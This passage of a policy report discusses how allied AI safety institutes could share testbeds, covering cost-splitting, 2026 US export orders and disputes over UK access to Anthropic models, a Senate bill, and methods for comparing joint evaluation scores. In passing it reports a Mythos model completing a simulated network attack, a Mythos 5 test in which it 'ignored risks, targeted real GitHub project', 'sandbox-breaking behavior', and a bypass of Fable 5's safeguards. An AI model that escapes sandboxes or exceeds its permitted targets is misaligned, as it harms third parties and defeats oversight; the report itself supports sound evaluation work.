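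Argonne's laboratory began work in 2013, and the one at Ispra opened later, as reported in Argonne National Laboratory's *New sister Interoperability Center opens in Europe*. A fact sheet by Argonne National Laboratory (2018) lists staff exchanges on the signals that pass between cars and chargers, and joint publications that were still in progress. The letter also proposed "round robin" testing, in which laboratories test the same equipment in turn and compare their findings. The letter set no deadlines or numbers of tests, so an outsider cannot easily judge whether the two sides did as much as they had hoped.

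This approach suits partners that do not want to expose their facilities to each other, and it gives each a backup if the other has to stop testing. Argonne also saved money by building on its existing vehicle and battery laboratories, but the first centre took about two years to open. Charging standards last long enough to justify that wait, but an AI test network might not.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

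Of the terms used at earlier facilities, the practical rules apply best to AI testbeds. Like the NRC's codes, an AI testbed needs an official version, a list of users and a duty to report errors. Like a military range, it needs expert staff, whose time is limited even if the owner can rent more computers. The differences between AI testbeds and earlier facilities mainly affect what the owner should charge and what it risks by lending.

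If the owner of a task suite charged only direct costs, a borrower would pay almost nothing for a full copy of a suite that took experts months to build, because software is so cheap to copy. The NRC had the same problem, and its combination of a yearly fee and technical work is a good solution. In return for its copy, an ally's institute could write new questions, check old ones or repair the network.

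Using an AI test can also damage it in a way that using a range or a reactor code does not. The NRC benefits when more people run its codes, and it lets former members keep using what they received. A secret question set loses value as more people and models are exposed to it. The military definition of direct costs offers a way to charge for this loss, because it includes resources that a test has "consumed or damaged". The participants could list a replacement price for each question set and agree that the borrower would pay it if the borrower's carelessness caused a leak. The owner could not enforce the payment under a non-binding memorandum, but an agreed price would at least prevent an argument about the amount.

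A government that visits a military range also brings equipment it controls, whereas one that tests an AI model usually depends on a private developer, which has not signed the memorandum and could withdraw the model halfway through. The host might then have reserved machines and staff for nothing. The participants should decide in advance who pays for cancelled time, and the simplest rule is to charge the institute that arranged access to the model.

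### What a joint campaign would cost

Suppose an ally borrows a simulated network from another institute and gives each of five models 12 attempts on it. At $168 per attempt, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the 60 attempts would cost $10,080.

The other figures are assumptions. The Owner's staff spend 30 working days on the campaign and the User's staff spend 40, at $800 a day. The machines cost $6,000 and the Owner's overheads $8,000. Building the network took six people five months, or 630 working days, and cost $504,000. The five months comes from Zero Energy, but the team size is invented. The Owner expects to use the network for eight campaigns before models outgrow it, so each campaign's share is $63,000.

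| Item | Cost | User pays direct costs | User pays full costs | Each side pays its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the models | $10,080 | User | User | User |
| Machines for the network | $6,000 | User | User | Owner |
| Owner's staff | $24,000 | User | User | Owner |
| Owner's overheads | $8,000 | Owner | User | Owner |
| Share of building the network | $63,000 | Owner | User | Owner |
| User's staff | $32,000 | User | User | User |
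| **User's total** | | **$72,080** | **$143,080** | **$42,080** |
| **Owner's total** | | **$71,000** | **$0** | **$101,000** |

Running the models accounts for only 7% of the total cost, so negotiators should spend more time on staff and construction. A more expensive model or a longer test could change that. At ten times the price per attempt, running the models would cost $100,800 and become the largest item.

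If each side pays its own costs, the accounts are simple, but the Owner bears about 70% of the expense. That is fair only if the User lends something of similar value in return. The illustrative annex has each side pay its own costs, and the participants should change this if only one side is lending.

Charging the User for direct costs splits the cost of this campaign almost equally. The User pays for the extra work it causes, and the Owner pays for a network it would have built anyway. This is probably the best rule for a one-way loan, especially if the User also contributes some work, as the NRC's members do.

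The full-cost rule is the riskiest for the User because it depends on a guess about how long the network will remain useful. If models outgrew the network after two campaigns instead of eight, the User's share of construction would rise to $252,000 and its total bill to $332,080. A User that paid so much could reasonably ask to own part of the network. Callan similarly conceded that foreign members had contributed to the nuclear codes for so long that they could claim "some degree of ownership". An Owner that wants to keep sole control should therefore pay for construction itself.

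Partners that regularly lend testbeds to each other could exchange testing days and keep a running balance. The US military can already trade air transport and refuelling with partner countries this way, and the U.S. Code limits the balance to 500 flight hours in either direction. In a separate exchange of surface transport, partners must settle any imbalance at least every five years. AI institutes should settle theirs at least once a year, because a day on an obsolete network is worth less than a day on a new one.

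### Charging for Energy Department resources

If the testbed belongs to the Energy Department, the two institutes may not be free to choose the rule. Under section 104 of S. 3952, the U.S. Senate bill on AI testbeds, the department and its national laboratories would provide computers, testbeds and expertise "on a reimbursable basis" and under a written agreement. NIST would have to repay Energy for what it used. The bill also specifies that it does not allow Commerce to spend Energy's money.

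The bill does not specify which costs NIST would have to repay, so the written agreement would have to specify them. In the example, Energy would bear the cost of building the network if it charged NIST only for direct costs, but would pass that cost on to NIST if it charged for full costs.

Section 104 also allows "the Secretary" to waive the charge when this is necessary or appropriate for Commerce's missions, but it does not specify which Secretary. In section 102, the term means the Secretary of Energy. The reference to Commerce's missions could suggest the Secretary of Commerce instead, who could then waive a charge that Commerce itself owed. Congress should specify which Secretary has this power before passing the bill, because a laboratory might hesitate to lend staff if another department could decide not to pay for them.

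The rule covers resources that the Department of Energy provides to the NSF, NIST and "any other applicable entities", but doesn't mention foreign governments. In a joint campaign, the department would therefore probably charge NIST, which might want the ally to pay a share. The ally should ask for an estimate before the campaign and have the implementing arrangement state the most it expects to pay. The charges would probably also attract attention in Congress, since the Department of Commerce would have to report the total value of these agreements within a year of the bill becoming law.

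## Getting the AI models into a shared testbed

Two governments cannot settle access to the strongest AI models on their own, because private companies own the models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers let government institutes test those models under voluntary agreements. In 2026 the US government also intervened in American developers' dealings with foreign testers, first with an export order and later, according to press reports, with a private request.

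### Developers' agreements with each government

The American centre made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as non-binding memoranda that gave the institute access to models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on safety feedback to the two companies.

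CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and other research. The centre has done more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that voluntary access works well for the US government. However, it is unclear whether the plan to share feedback with Britain survived the renegotiation.

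UK AISI arranges its own access to AI models. Narayan (2025), the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament in a written answer that the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023 in voluntary collaboration with developers. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests, so the public usually learns about a gap in access from a developer or the press.

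The British institute has sometimes had very good access to models. In April 2026, it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

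Testing before release is valuable because the developer can still change the model's safeguards before the public uses it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, and had changed its defences in response to what they found. An institute that receives the model only after release can still find faults, but users may already be exposed to them.

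A joint test of an unreleased model therefore needs the developer's consent for both institutes to take part. It also needs the US government not to object, and the events of June 2026 showed that allies could not assume this.

### The export order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that let the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for general use. A British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had received both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

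On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

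The order is well documented. The government did not publish the letter, but *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg article in Business Standard, quotes it at length. Reuters also saw a copy, and a US official confirmed the directive.

The reasons for the order are less certain. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the method too narrow to justify withdrawing the model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a third account, from a single source, that officials feared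 a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The order covered allied testers, although none of these accounts suggests that the US government distrusted them.

Britain may have asked for an exemption. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Keir Starmer's government lobbied for one and that the American side gave it "zero chance". But according to a Russian-language summary on vc.ru, *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, Starmer's spokesman denied to Politico that Britain had made such a request.

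On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Four days later, he lifted the whole order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Fable 5 returned to general use, while Mythos 5 went back to a limited group of approved American organisations. Yet UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so it must have had access under a separate arrangement.

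### Whether an ally's access is an export

American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, called a "deemed export". An allied tester could therefore need a licence even while visiting the American centre.

Remote access is the hardest case, because the tester sends questions to the model and receives answers without holding a copy of it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, describes three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. But in the June letter, the department treated remote access to Anthropic's models as something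 it could control.

Mayer Brown doubts that existing law gives the department this power. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access, and this suggests that the department needs new authority. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, but applied it to every foreign person in the world.

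Hoefer points out, however, that the government has long been able to control intangible code, so applying export law to an AI model is not absurd. The difficulty is deciding whether a developer whose model answers a question exports the weights, the act of producing the answer, or the capability itself. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court, but the case may end without an answer because the government has lifted the order.

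The table shows how the department's older view and the June letter would probably apply to an allied institute.

| How the ally tests the model | Older view | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| It receives a copy of the weights | An export, which needs a licence if the weights are controlled | Needs a licence |
| It uses the model remotely from its own country | Not an export | Needs a licence |
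| Its staff use the model while visiting the American centre | A deemed export only if they receive controlled technology | Needs a licence |
| American staff run its test and send back the scores | Not an export of the model | Probably needs no licence for the model |

American staff could run an ally's tests even under an order like the one in June, so having them do it is a useful backup. But they would need to check the results before sending them, because a log containing working attack code could require its own licence.

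The June order applied to only two models and is no longer in force. But the Commerce Department has not clearly abandoned its new interpretation, and it could send a similar letter to any developer without warning. An ally should therefore ask for written permission that covers its named testers before a joint test begins. Both NIST and the office that issues export licences belong to the department, so it could prepare this permission together with the testbed memorandum. The 26 June exemption for trusted partners is a useful precedent because it covered their foreign employees.

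### The dispute over British access

The next problem did not involve an export order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a later Financial Times report that the company had not given UK AISI the model to test before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations.

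UK AISI confirmed that it did not have the model. In a letter published that month, it wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic's announcement also limited the model to a set of American organisations. The company added that it was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible.

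Anthropic did not publicly explain why it left out the British institute. British officials thought the company was falling into line with the Trump administration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That is plausible, since the company was coordinating access with the US government, but this coordination doesn't show that anyone ordered it to exclude Britain.

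UK AISI still had access to at least one American model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in the same letter that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not respond. The sources for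 the request are unnamed, though they include officials of both governments.

A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable, because anyone with access to a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software could exploit those flaws. A head start would give American agencies time to fix the most serious ones. That would justify a delay but not a permanent refusal.

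The official's other reason was that the developers are American companies and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The claim about policy is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to Mythos in April and to GPT-6 Astra later in the year. It could be accurate if American testers had finished with both models before UK AISI received them, but the public accounts do not show whether they had.

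The British government said publicly that no country could deal with the risks alone, because they cross national borders. Its officials played down the effect of the request and stressed that they were working closely with the United States. Britain had good reason to avoid a public dispute. It has no major AI developer of its own, so its institute depends on the goodwill of American companies and officials. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was also at the United Nations that week, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI between other countries.

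On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the US government had withdrawn the request within three weeks and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Narayan gave a speech the next day that supported the report. According to NDTV Profit, the minister said Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Narayan also confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. But Google makes that model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the example did not show that those two companies had resumed sharing.

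Clearer evidence came in November. UK AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The new arrangement may not last. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published terms for British access, so the White House could make the same request again. An ally should therefore include the Office of the National Cyber Director in its negotiations, especially if some senior CAISSI officials begin reporting to the director, as the White House reportedly plans.

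### The conflict within the Senate bill

S. 3952 would not give an ally a right to test American models. The American centre would work with information that is public or that companies provide voluntarily, and would get no new enforcement powers.

The U.S. Senate bill could also make sharing harder. Under Section 101, the centre would coordinate with allies on building testbeds, but subsection (f) of the new law that section would create restricts what the centre can bring to those testbeds. If a company voluntarily provides material it considers confidential, the bill would limit access to "the private sector person and the Center". The company alone decides what is confidential, and the bill includes no explicit exception for an ally, even one the company has approved.

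The two provisions are compatible if the partners share only the testbed. The centre could help an ally build a simulated network, and each institute could then test models it had obtained itself. The provisions conflict when the partners want to test an unreleased model together and a company gave the centre a copy or access in confidence.

Test results are a less certain case because the centre produces a score itself, so the score is arguably not material that the company "provided". But a detailed log would contain the model's answers and might reveal how its safeguards work. The bill allows the centre to release "aggregated, deidentified information" to contributing companies, the public and other agencies. It defines agencies as parts of the US executive branch, so an ally would receive this information only as a member of the public. This exception would probably not cover a score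 for one named, unreleased model, because that score is neither aggregated nor deidentified.

Section 102 has a similar limit for the joint testbed programme of the Commerce and Energy Departments, under which only the company and NIST could see the confidential material. Read literally, this would exclude even the Energy Department's laboratories, which the programme is meant to use. The drafters may therefore have written both limits too narrowly by accident, rather than to keep allies out. The bill also has a separate provision barring organisations controlled by certain hostile governments from using the centre's resources, which would be unnecessary if the bill already excluded every foreign organisation.

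The limits serve a purpose because developers might stop volunteering unreleased models and security information if the centre could pass them to other governments at its own discretion. Congress could protect developers and still allow joint tests by adding one recipient to section 101(f): "a testing institute of an allied government that the private sector person has approved in writing". It should add the national laboratories to section 102 in the same way.

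Until Congress makes such a change, a developer could avoid the problem by giving the model directly to both institutes, because the limit appears to cover only what the centre receives. The developer could also choose not to label certain results confidential. Both solutions require the developer to cooperate for each model.

### Ways to make access more reliable

A developer, the American centre and an allied institute could sign a three-way agreement for a joint test. It would specify the version of the model, whether its safeguards are on, who may use it, and which results each institute may see or publish. This is the clearest arrangement for a particularly sensitive model because all three parties accept the same terms. But negotiating each agreement separately would be slow. The five developers with announced American agreements and three allied institutes would need 15 agreements,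 so the centre should write a standard form.

Advance consent would be quicker for routine tests. When the centre makes or renews an agreement with a developer, it could ask the developer to approve a list of allied institutes and the kinds of results they may receive. The developer could exclude a model by giving notice. An ally would still depend on the company's willingness to share, but would not have to negotiate each time.

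Neither arrangement would stop the US government from intervening. A paper that the University of Surrey publicised after the June order recommends that mid-sized countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from the US government would have helped Britain in both disputes, but it cannot oblige a company to provide its model. Most realistically, the developer would agree to provide the model, and the US government would state that it does not intend to prevent this except under agreed conditions.

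One of those conditions could be a fixed period for American review. The June executive order allows up to a month of vetting before release, and if the US government used the whole month alone, an ally would have no time left to test. If a developer provides a model 20 working days before release, the American centre could test it alone for the first ten, and both institutes could test it for the other ten. This would meet the US official's stated aim of securing American systems first, although some flaws would take longer to fix.

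To address the fear that foreign spies might obtain the model, the US government would need assurances about the ally's staff, computers and records. A fixed review period would not provide these. The agreement needs separate terms for security and for the length of the review, or an official worried about security could keep extending the review.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities around the start of August and was discussing the next steps. An ally could ask to join that process, which would be simpler than creating a second timetable for developers to follow.

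The illustrative testbed annex leaves each participant to obtain permission from developers. For joint tests of unreleased American models, the participants could add these terms:

1. Consent. The American centre intends to ask each developer to approve the allied institute in advance. A developer may exclude any model.
2. Review. If the US government wants to test a model first, it intends to finish within ten working days of receiving it. It may extend this once, by five working days, and intends to give the ally its reasons in writing.
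3. Notice. A Participant whose government asks a developer to delay or withhold a model intends to tell the other within one working day.
4. Export. The American side intends to obtain any export permission for the ally's named testers before the joint test begins.

The notice term may be the most useful of the four because it is a small commitment and would give the ally a chance to object before losing its place in the test. The American centre needs authorisation from the White House and the export office to sign for them, so both should approve the wording first.

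For each joint test, the institutes should also choose a substitute model that both can already use, such as one with public weights. If a developer or the US government withdrew the original model, the institutes could still use the machines and staff time they had reserved.

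## Running a joint test whose results can be compared

Two institutes with access to the same model can get different scores from the same test. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. The American institute scored the model at 96.4% and the Singaporean one at 89.9%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the gap came from different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different ways of extracting its final answer. After the institutes shared their code and logs and fixed the problem, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

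### The joint tests so far

| Published | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US and UK | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards |
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, and questions in 14 languages |
| December 2024 | US and UK | OpenAI o1 | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| February 2025 | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safety prompts in ten languages |
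| February 2025 | UK | Mistral Large | 40 hacking tasks in two languages; 13,000 prompts from France |
| July 2025 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variants | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each of nine languages |
| July 2025 | UK, EU and Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking tasks |

The American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their developers released them. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on Claude and published only the American results for biology. The technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also describes each institute's methods separately.

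Dividing the work lets two institutes cover more subjects in the short time before a release. But if they run different tests, neither can check the other's results. A memorandum should therefore state whether a joint test is meant to cover more ground or to check results. The institutes can do some of both by dividing most of the tasks and each running the same smaller set.

The other tests in the table are the Network's three published exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study of which institutes controlled these exercises, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later ones. The United States helped to lead the November 2024 pilot, contributed only analysis to the February 2025 exercise and did not take part in the July 2025 exercise. Since then it has worked with Britain on the 2026 assessment of Kimi K3.

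The models tested in these exercises are now old, and the institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods. Their most practical finding was that a common set-up saves time. In the February 2025 cyber tests, the institutes agreed on the prompts in advance and used one harness, Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster than in the pilot, when the institutes used two harnesses and had to reconcile their methods afterwards.

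### The procedure

The Network published its current guidance in July 2026 as NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using its own abbreviation. Together with the lessons of the exercises, it suggests this order of work:

1. Agree on the question and on how the answer will be used.
2. Fix the model version, its host and whether its safeguards are on.
3. Fix the versions of the task suite and the harness.
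4. Fix the prompts, the tools the model may use, and the limits on tokens and time.
5. Fix the number of attempts and the scoring rules.
6. Try a few tasks, correct any faults, and then freeze the plan.
7. Run the full test separately, without seeing the partner's scores.
8. Exchange item-level records, which show the result of every attempt at every task.
9. Explain the differences, and rerun tasks that a fault affected.
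10. Publish both institutes' results with the settings and the uncertainty.

The guidance should be easy for the American side to accept. It builds on a NIST document, and CAISI (2026) wrote that the consensus emerging from the Network's talks reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. However, the guidance mainly covers tests that software can score, such as question sets. It leaves out tests of safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for the problems of AI agents. The Network plans to work on agents next, according to AISI. Until it does, institutes that want to test agents on a shared simulated network will have to write more of the plan themselves.

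### Agreeing on the question and the settings

France's institute, whose advice AISI summarises, recommends starting from the decision a test will inform and asking which results would change it. The answer affects how the institutes should write their prompts. To check each other's work, they need identical prompts. To find out the most a model can do, each should adapt its prompts to the model, but their scores will then partly reflect how well they adapted them.

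The pilot's reading-comprehension test, SQuAD2.0, shows how large this effect can be. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The other two gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 for accuracy in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean one and 73.3 in the British one. Each score may be correct for its own prompt, so averaging them would be a mistake.

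A good plan is for the institutes to run the model with a common prompt first, and then for each to try to get the best performance it can and report that score separately. NAAIMES advises evaluators to improve their prompts on different tasks from the ones they use for the final score. Testers who use the same tasks for both may fit the prompt to the test questions and overestimate the model. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the suite for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

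Institutes that test a model under the same name may still be testing different versions of it. Companies that host a model may compress its weights to save money or limit how much text it can process at once, and either change can alter its answers. NAAIMES recommends a small trial to check that scores are close to those the developer has published. An unreleased model has no published scores, so the institutes should ask the developer for its own results on a few tasks. They should also ask the developer not to update the model during the test.

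For the July 2025 cyber tests, the British, European and Australian testers started with a common set-up, then each changed particular settings while keeping the rest constant. The common set-up allowed ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and tools for running commands and Python code. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of these changes.

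Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on one set of tasks fell by about 39%. The other model's score changed much less, perhaps because other settings already limited its randomness. The same report's list of key findings attributes the decline to the wrong model, and readers can catch the error only because the report also includes the detailed results.

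Doubling the token limit to five million produced almost no extra successes. One model often used up its tokens, but it was mostly repeating plans that had already failed. Seah and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for more capable models and suggest testing several limits on a comparable model first.

They also estimated how the models would have done under lower token limits, without running them again, by counting an attempt as a success only if the model had solved the task before reaching the lower limit. Two institutes that used different limits could compare their results in the same way if they recorded how many tokens each attempt used. The estimate might be wrong if the model was told its limit and worked differently because of it.

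Removing one of the tools had only a modest effect on scores because the models worked around this, for example by running Python through the command line. But on one set of tasks, removing the Python tool increased token use 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. The institutes should therefore give the model the same tools, even if they expect similar scores with different ones.

More attempts reduce the effect of luck, although in this exercise the uncertainty fell little after about five attempts. The institutes also need to agree on how to combine the attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack, which one institute could report as a 10% success rate and another could count as solving the task.

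### Checking the automated scores

A program can check a mathematics answer, but judging whether a model has helped with fraud requires interpretation. Institutes often give this job to another AI model, called a judge, because human review is slow and expensive. In the 2025 exercises, human reviewers checked the judges' decisions in every language.

The February exercise tested two models on privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to manipulation. Singapore ran the tests, and institutes whose staff spoke the languages reviewed the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that the judge and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. They disagreed most often when the model gave a warning but then provided harmful content,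 and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

Judging agents was harder. In July 2025, two models acted as agents on tasks that could lead them to commit fraud or leak private information. Human reviewers found that one behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Two other models also judged the agents' behavior. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%.

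Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most kinds of risk. The languages themselves may be only part of the reason, because the developer of the less accurate judge claims support only for English, and translation mistakes sometimes broke the tools the agents were supposed to use. A comparison between languages that relied on these judges could have been badly wrong. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so a model could look less safe in Mandarin than in another language purely because of the scoring.

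Before a joint test, people fluent in each language should score a sample of answers without seeing the judge's decisions. If their scores differ greatly from the judge's in a language, the institutes can improve the judge's instructions or have people score the answers in that language. Japan's or South Korea's institute, for instance, could provide fluent reviewers in return for time on an American testbed.

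Human scores also need checking. In the July exercise, reviewers disagreed about whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some reviewers chose pass or fail for every unclear case, while others marked such cases as impossible to assess. Institutes should settle cases like these before the full run, while nobody knows how each decision would affect the score.

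### Running the test separately

Singapore ran most of the multilingual tests on its own platform in both 2025 exercises. This saved the other institutes work, but a fault in the platform could have affected every language. In the pilot, Singapore's error was discovered because two other institutes had run the same questions. Australia and Japan provided a similar check in February 2025 by repeating the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems.

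In a test meant to check results, each institute should run the whole common set itself. Both should finish before either sees the other's scores, then exchange records at the same time. Otherwise, the institute that finishes second might look for faults only if its score differs from its partner's.

NAAIMES also recommends preregistration, in which the testers record and approve their plan before they start testing the model. This matters most for an unreleased model, because access may be short. Two institutes with ten working days of access and no agreed plan, for example, could spend much of that time discussing prompts.

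### A worked comparison

Suppose two institutes each test the same model on the same 200 tasks, with one attempt per task. Institute A reports that the model succeeded on 116 tasks (58%), and Institute B reports 100 (50%). They want to know whether chance alone could explain the gap of eight percentage points.

The usual measure is the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in a result. A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance alone. If the institutes exchange only their totals, they can treat the two runs as independent samples:

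Standard error = √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) ≈ 0.050

The gap is 0.08, or about 1.6 standard errors. If the two set-ups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. The institutes could reasonably conclude that they had found no clear difference.

But the runs are not independent samples, because both institutes used the same tasks. Item-level records show how the results match up:

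| | B solved it | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| **A solved it** | 92 | 24 |
| **A failed** | 8 | 76 |

The runs agree on 168 tasks, most of which were probably either easy or very hard for this model. Those tasks add nothing to the gap. It comes entirely from the 32 tasks on which the runs disagree, and A solved 24 of those. The calculation for matched results uses these numbers:

Standard error = √(24 + 8 − (24 − 8)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.028

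The same gap is now about 2.9 standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. The two set-ups probably differ in some way, and the institutes have a list of 32 tasks they can check to find the difference.

Nobody could have worked this out from the totals. A and B would also score 58% and 50% if A solved every task that B solved and 16 more, and the gap would then be about 4.2 standard errors. At the other extreme, A could have solved 100 tasks that B failed while B solved 84 that A failed, and the gap would be only about 1.2 standard errors. The institutes could not tell these cases apart if they exchanged only overall scores. The memorandum should therefore provide for sharing item-level records from the start, since an institute whose score looks wrong may be reluctant to hand them over later.

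The number of tasks in the final test matters too. If the institutes had used 150 of the 200 tasks to improve their prompts and kept 50 for the final test, the same pattern of results would give a gap of only about 1.4 standard errors. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb for reasons like this, and recommends calculating in advance how many tasks a test needs. With a fixed common prompt, the institutes need only a few tasks for the trial run and can keep nearly all the rest for the comparison.

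### What the calculation leaves out

With one attempt at each task, the institutes cannot tell which of the 32 disagreements reflect a lasting difference and which were luck. Luck can account for many of them. In one set of tasks from the July 2025 cyber tests, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the tasks, and the other did so on 57%, with the same settings each time. If each institute attempts every task several times, the two can compare their success rates task by task.

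The calculation also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Suppose the 200 tasks are 40 groups of five similar ones, and the difference between A and B is the same for every task in a group. The suite would then provide only as much evidence as 40 unrelated tasks, and the gap would be about 1.3 standard errors instead of 2.9. An attack on a simulated network raises the same problem, because an agent that fails at an early step may never reach the later ones. The institutes should count a 32-step attack as one long task rather than 32 separate ones.

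Some errors affect a whole run. If B's host served a damaged version of the model that day, B would probably fail more tasks, and the calculation could correctly detect a difference without showing that the host caused it. Running the full test again on another day would help. A judge that is too lenient in both runs is harder to detect because it could raise both scores without changing the gap between them.

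The result also applies only to the chosen prompt, settings and tasks. Another reasonable prompt might reverse the gap, and 200 puzzles may be a poor guide to attacks on real companies. Seah and colleagues used UK AISI's statistical software, HiBayES, to estimate the effects of several settings together while allowing for differences between tasks and between sets of tasks. This can help with part of the problem, but HiBayES cannot correct for a setting that nobody varied or for a badly chosen set of tasks.

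### Explaining the differences and publishing

The institutes should begin with the logs of the tasks on which they disagree. They can sort the disagreements by cause, such as a broken tool, a token limit, a scoring error or luck. In the July 2025 exercise, the instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

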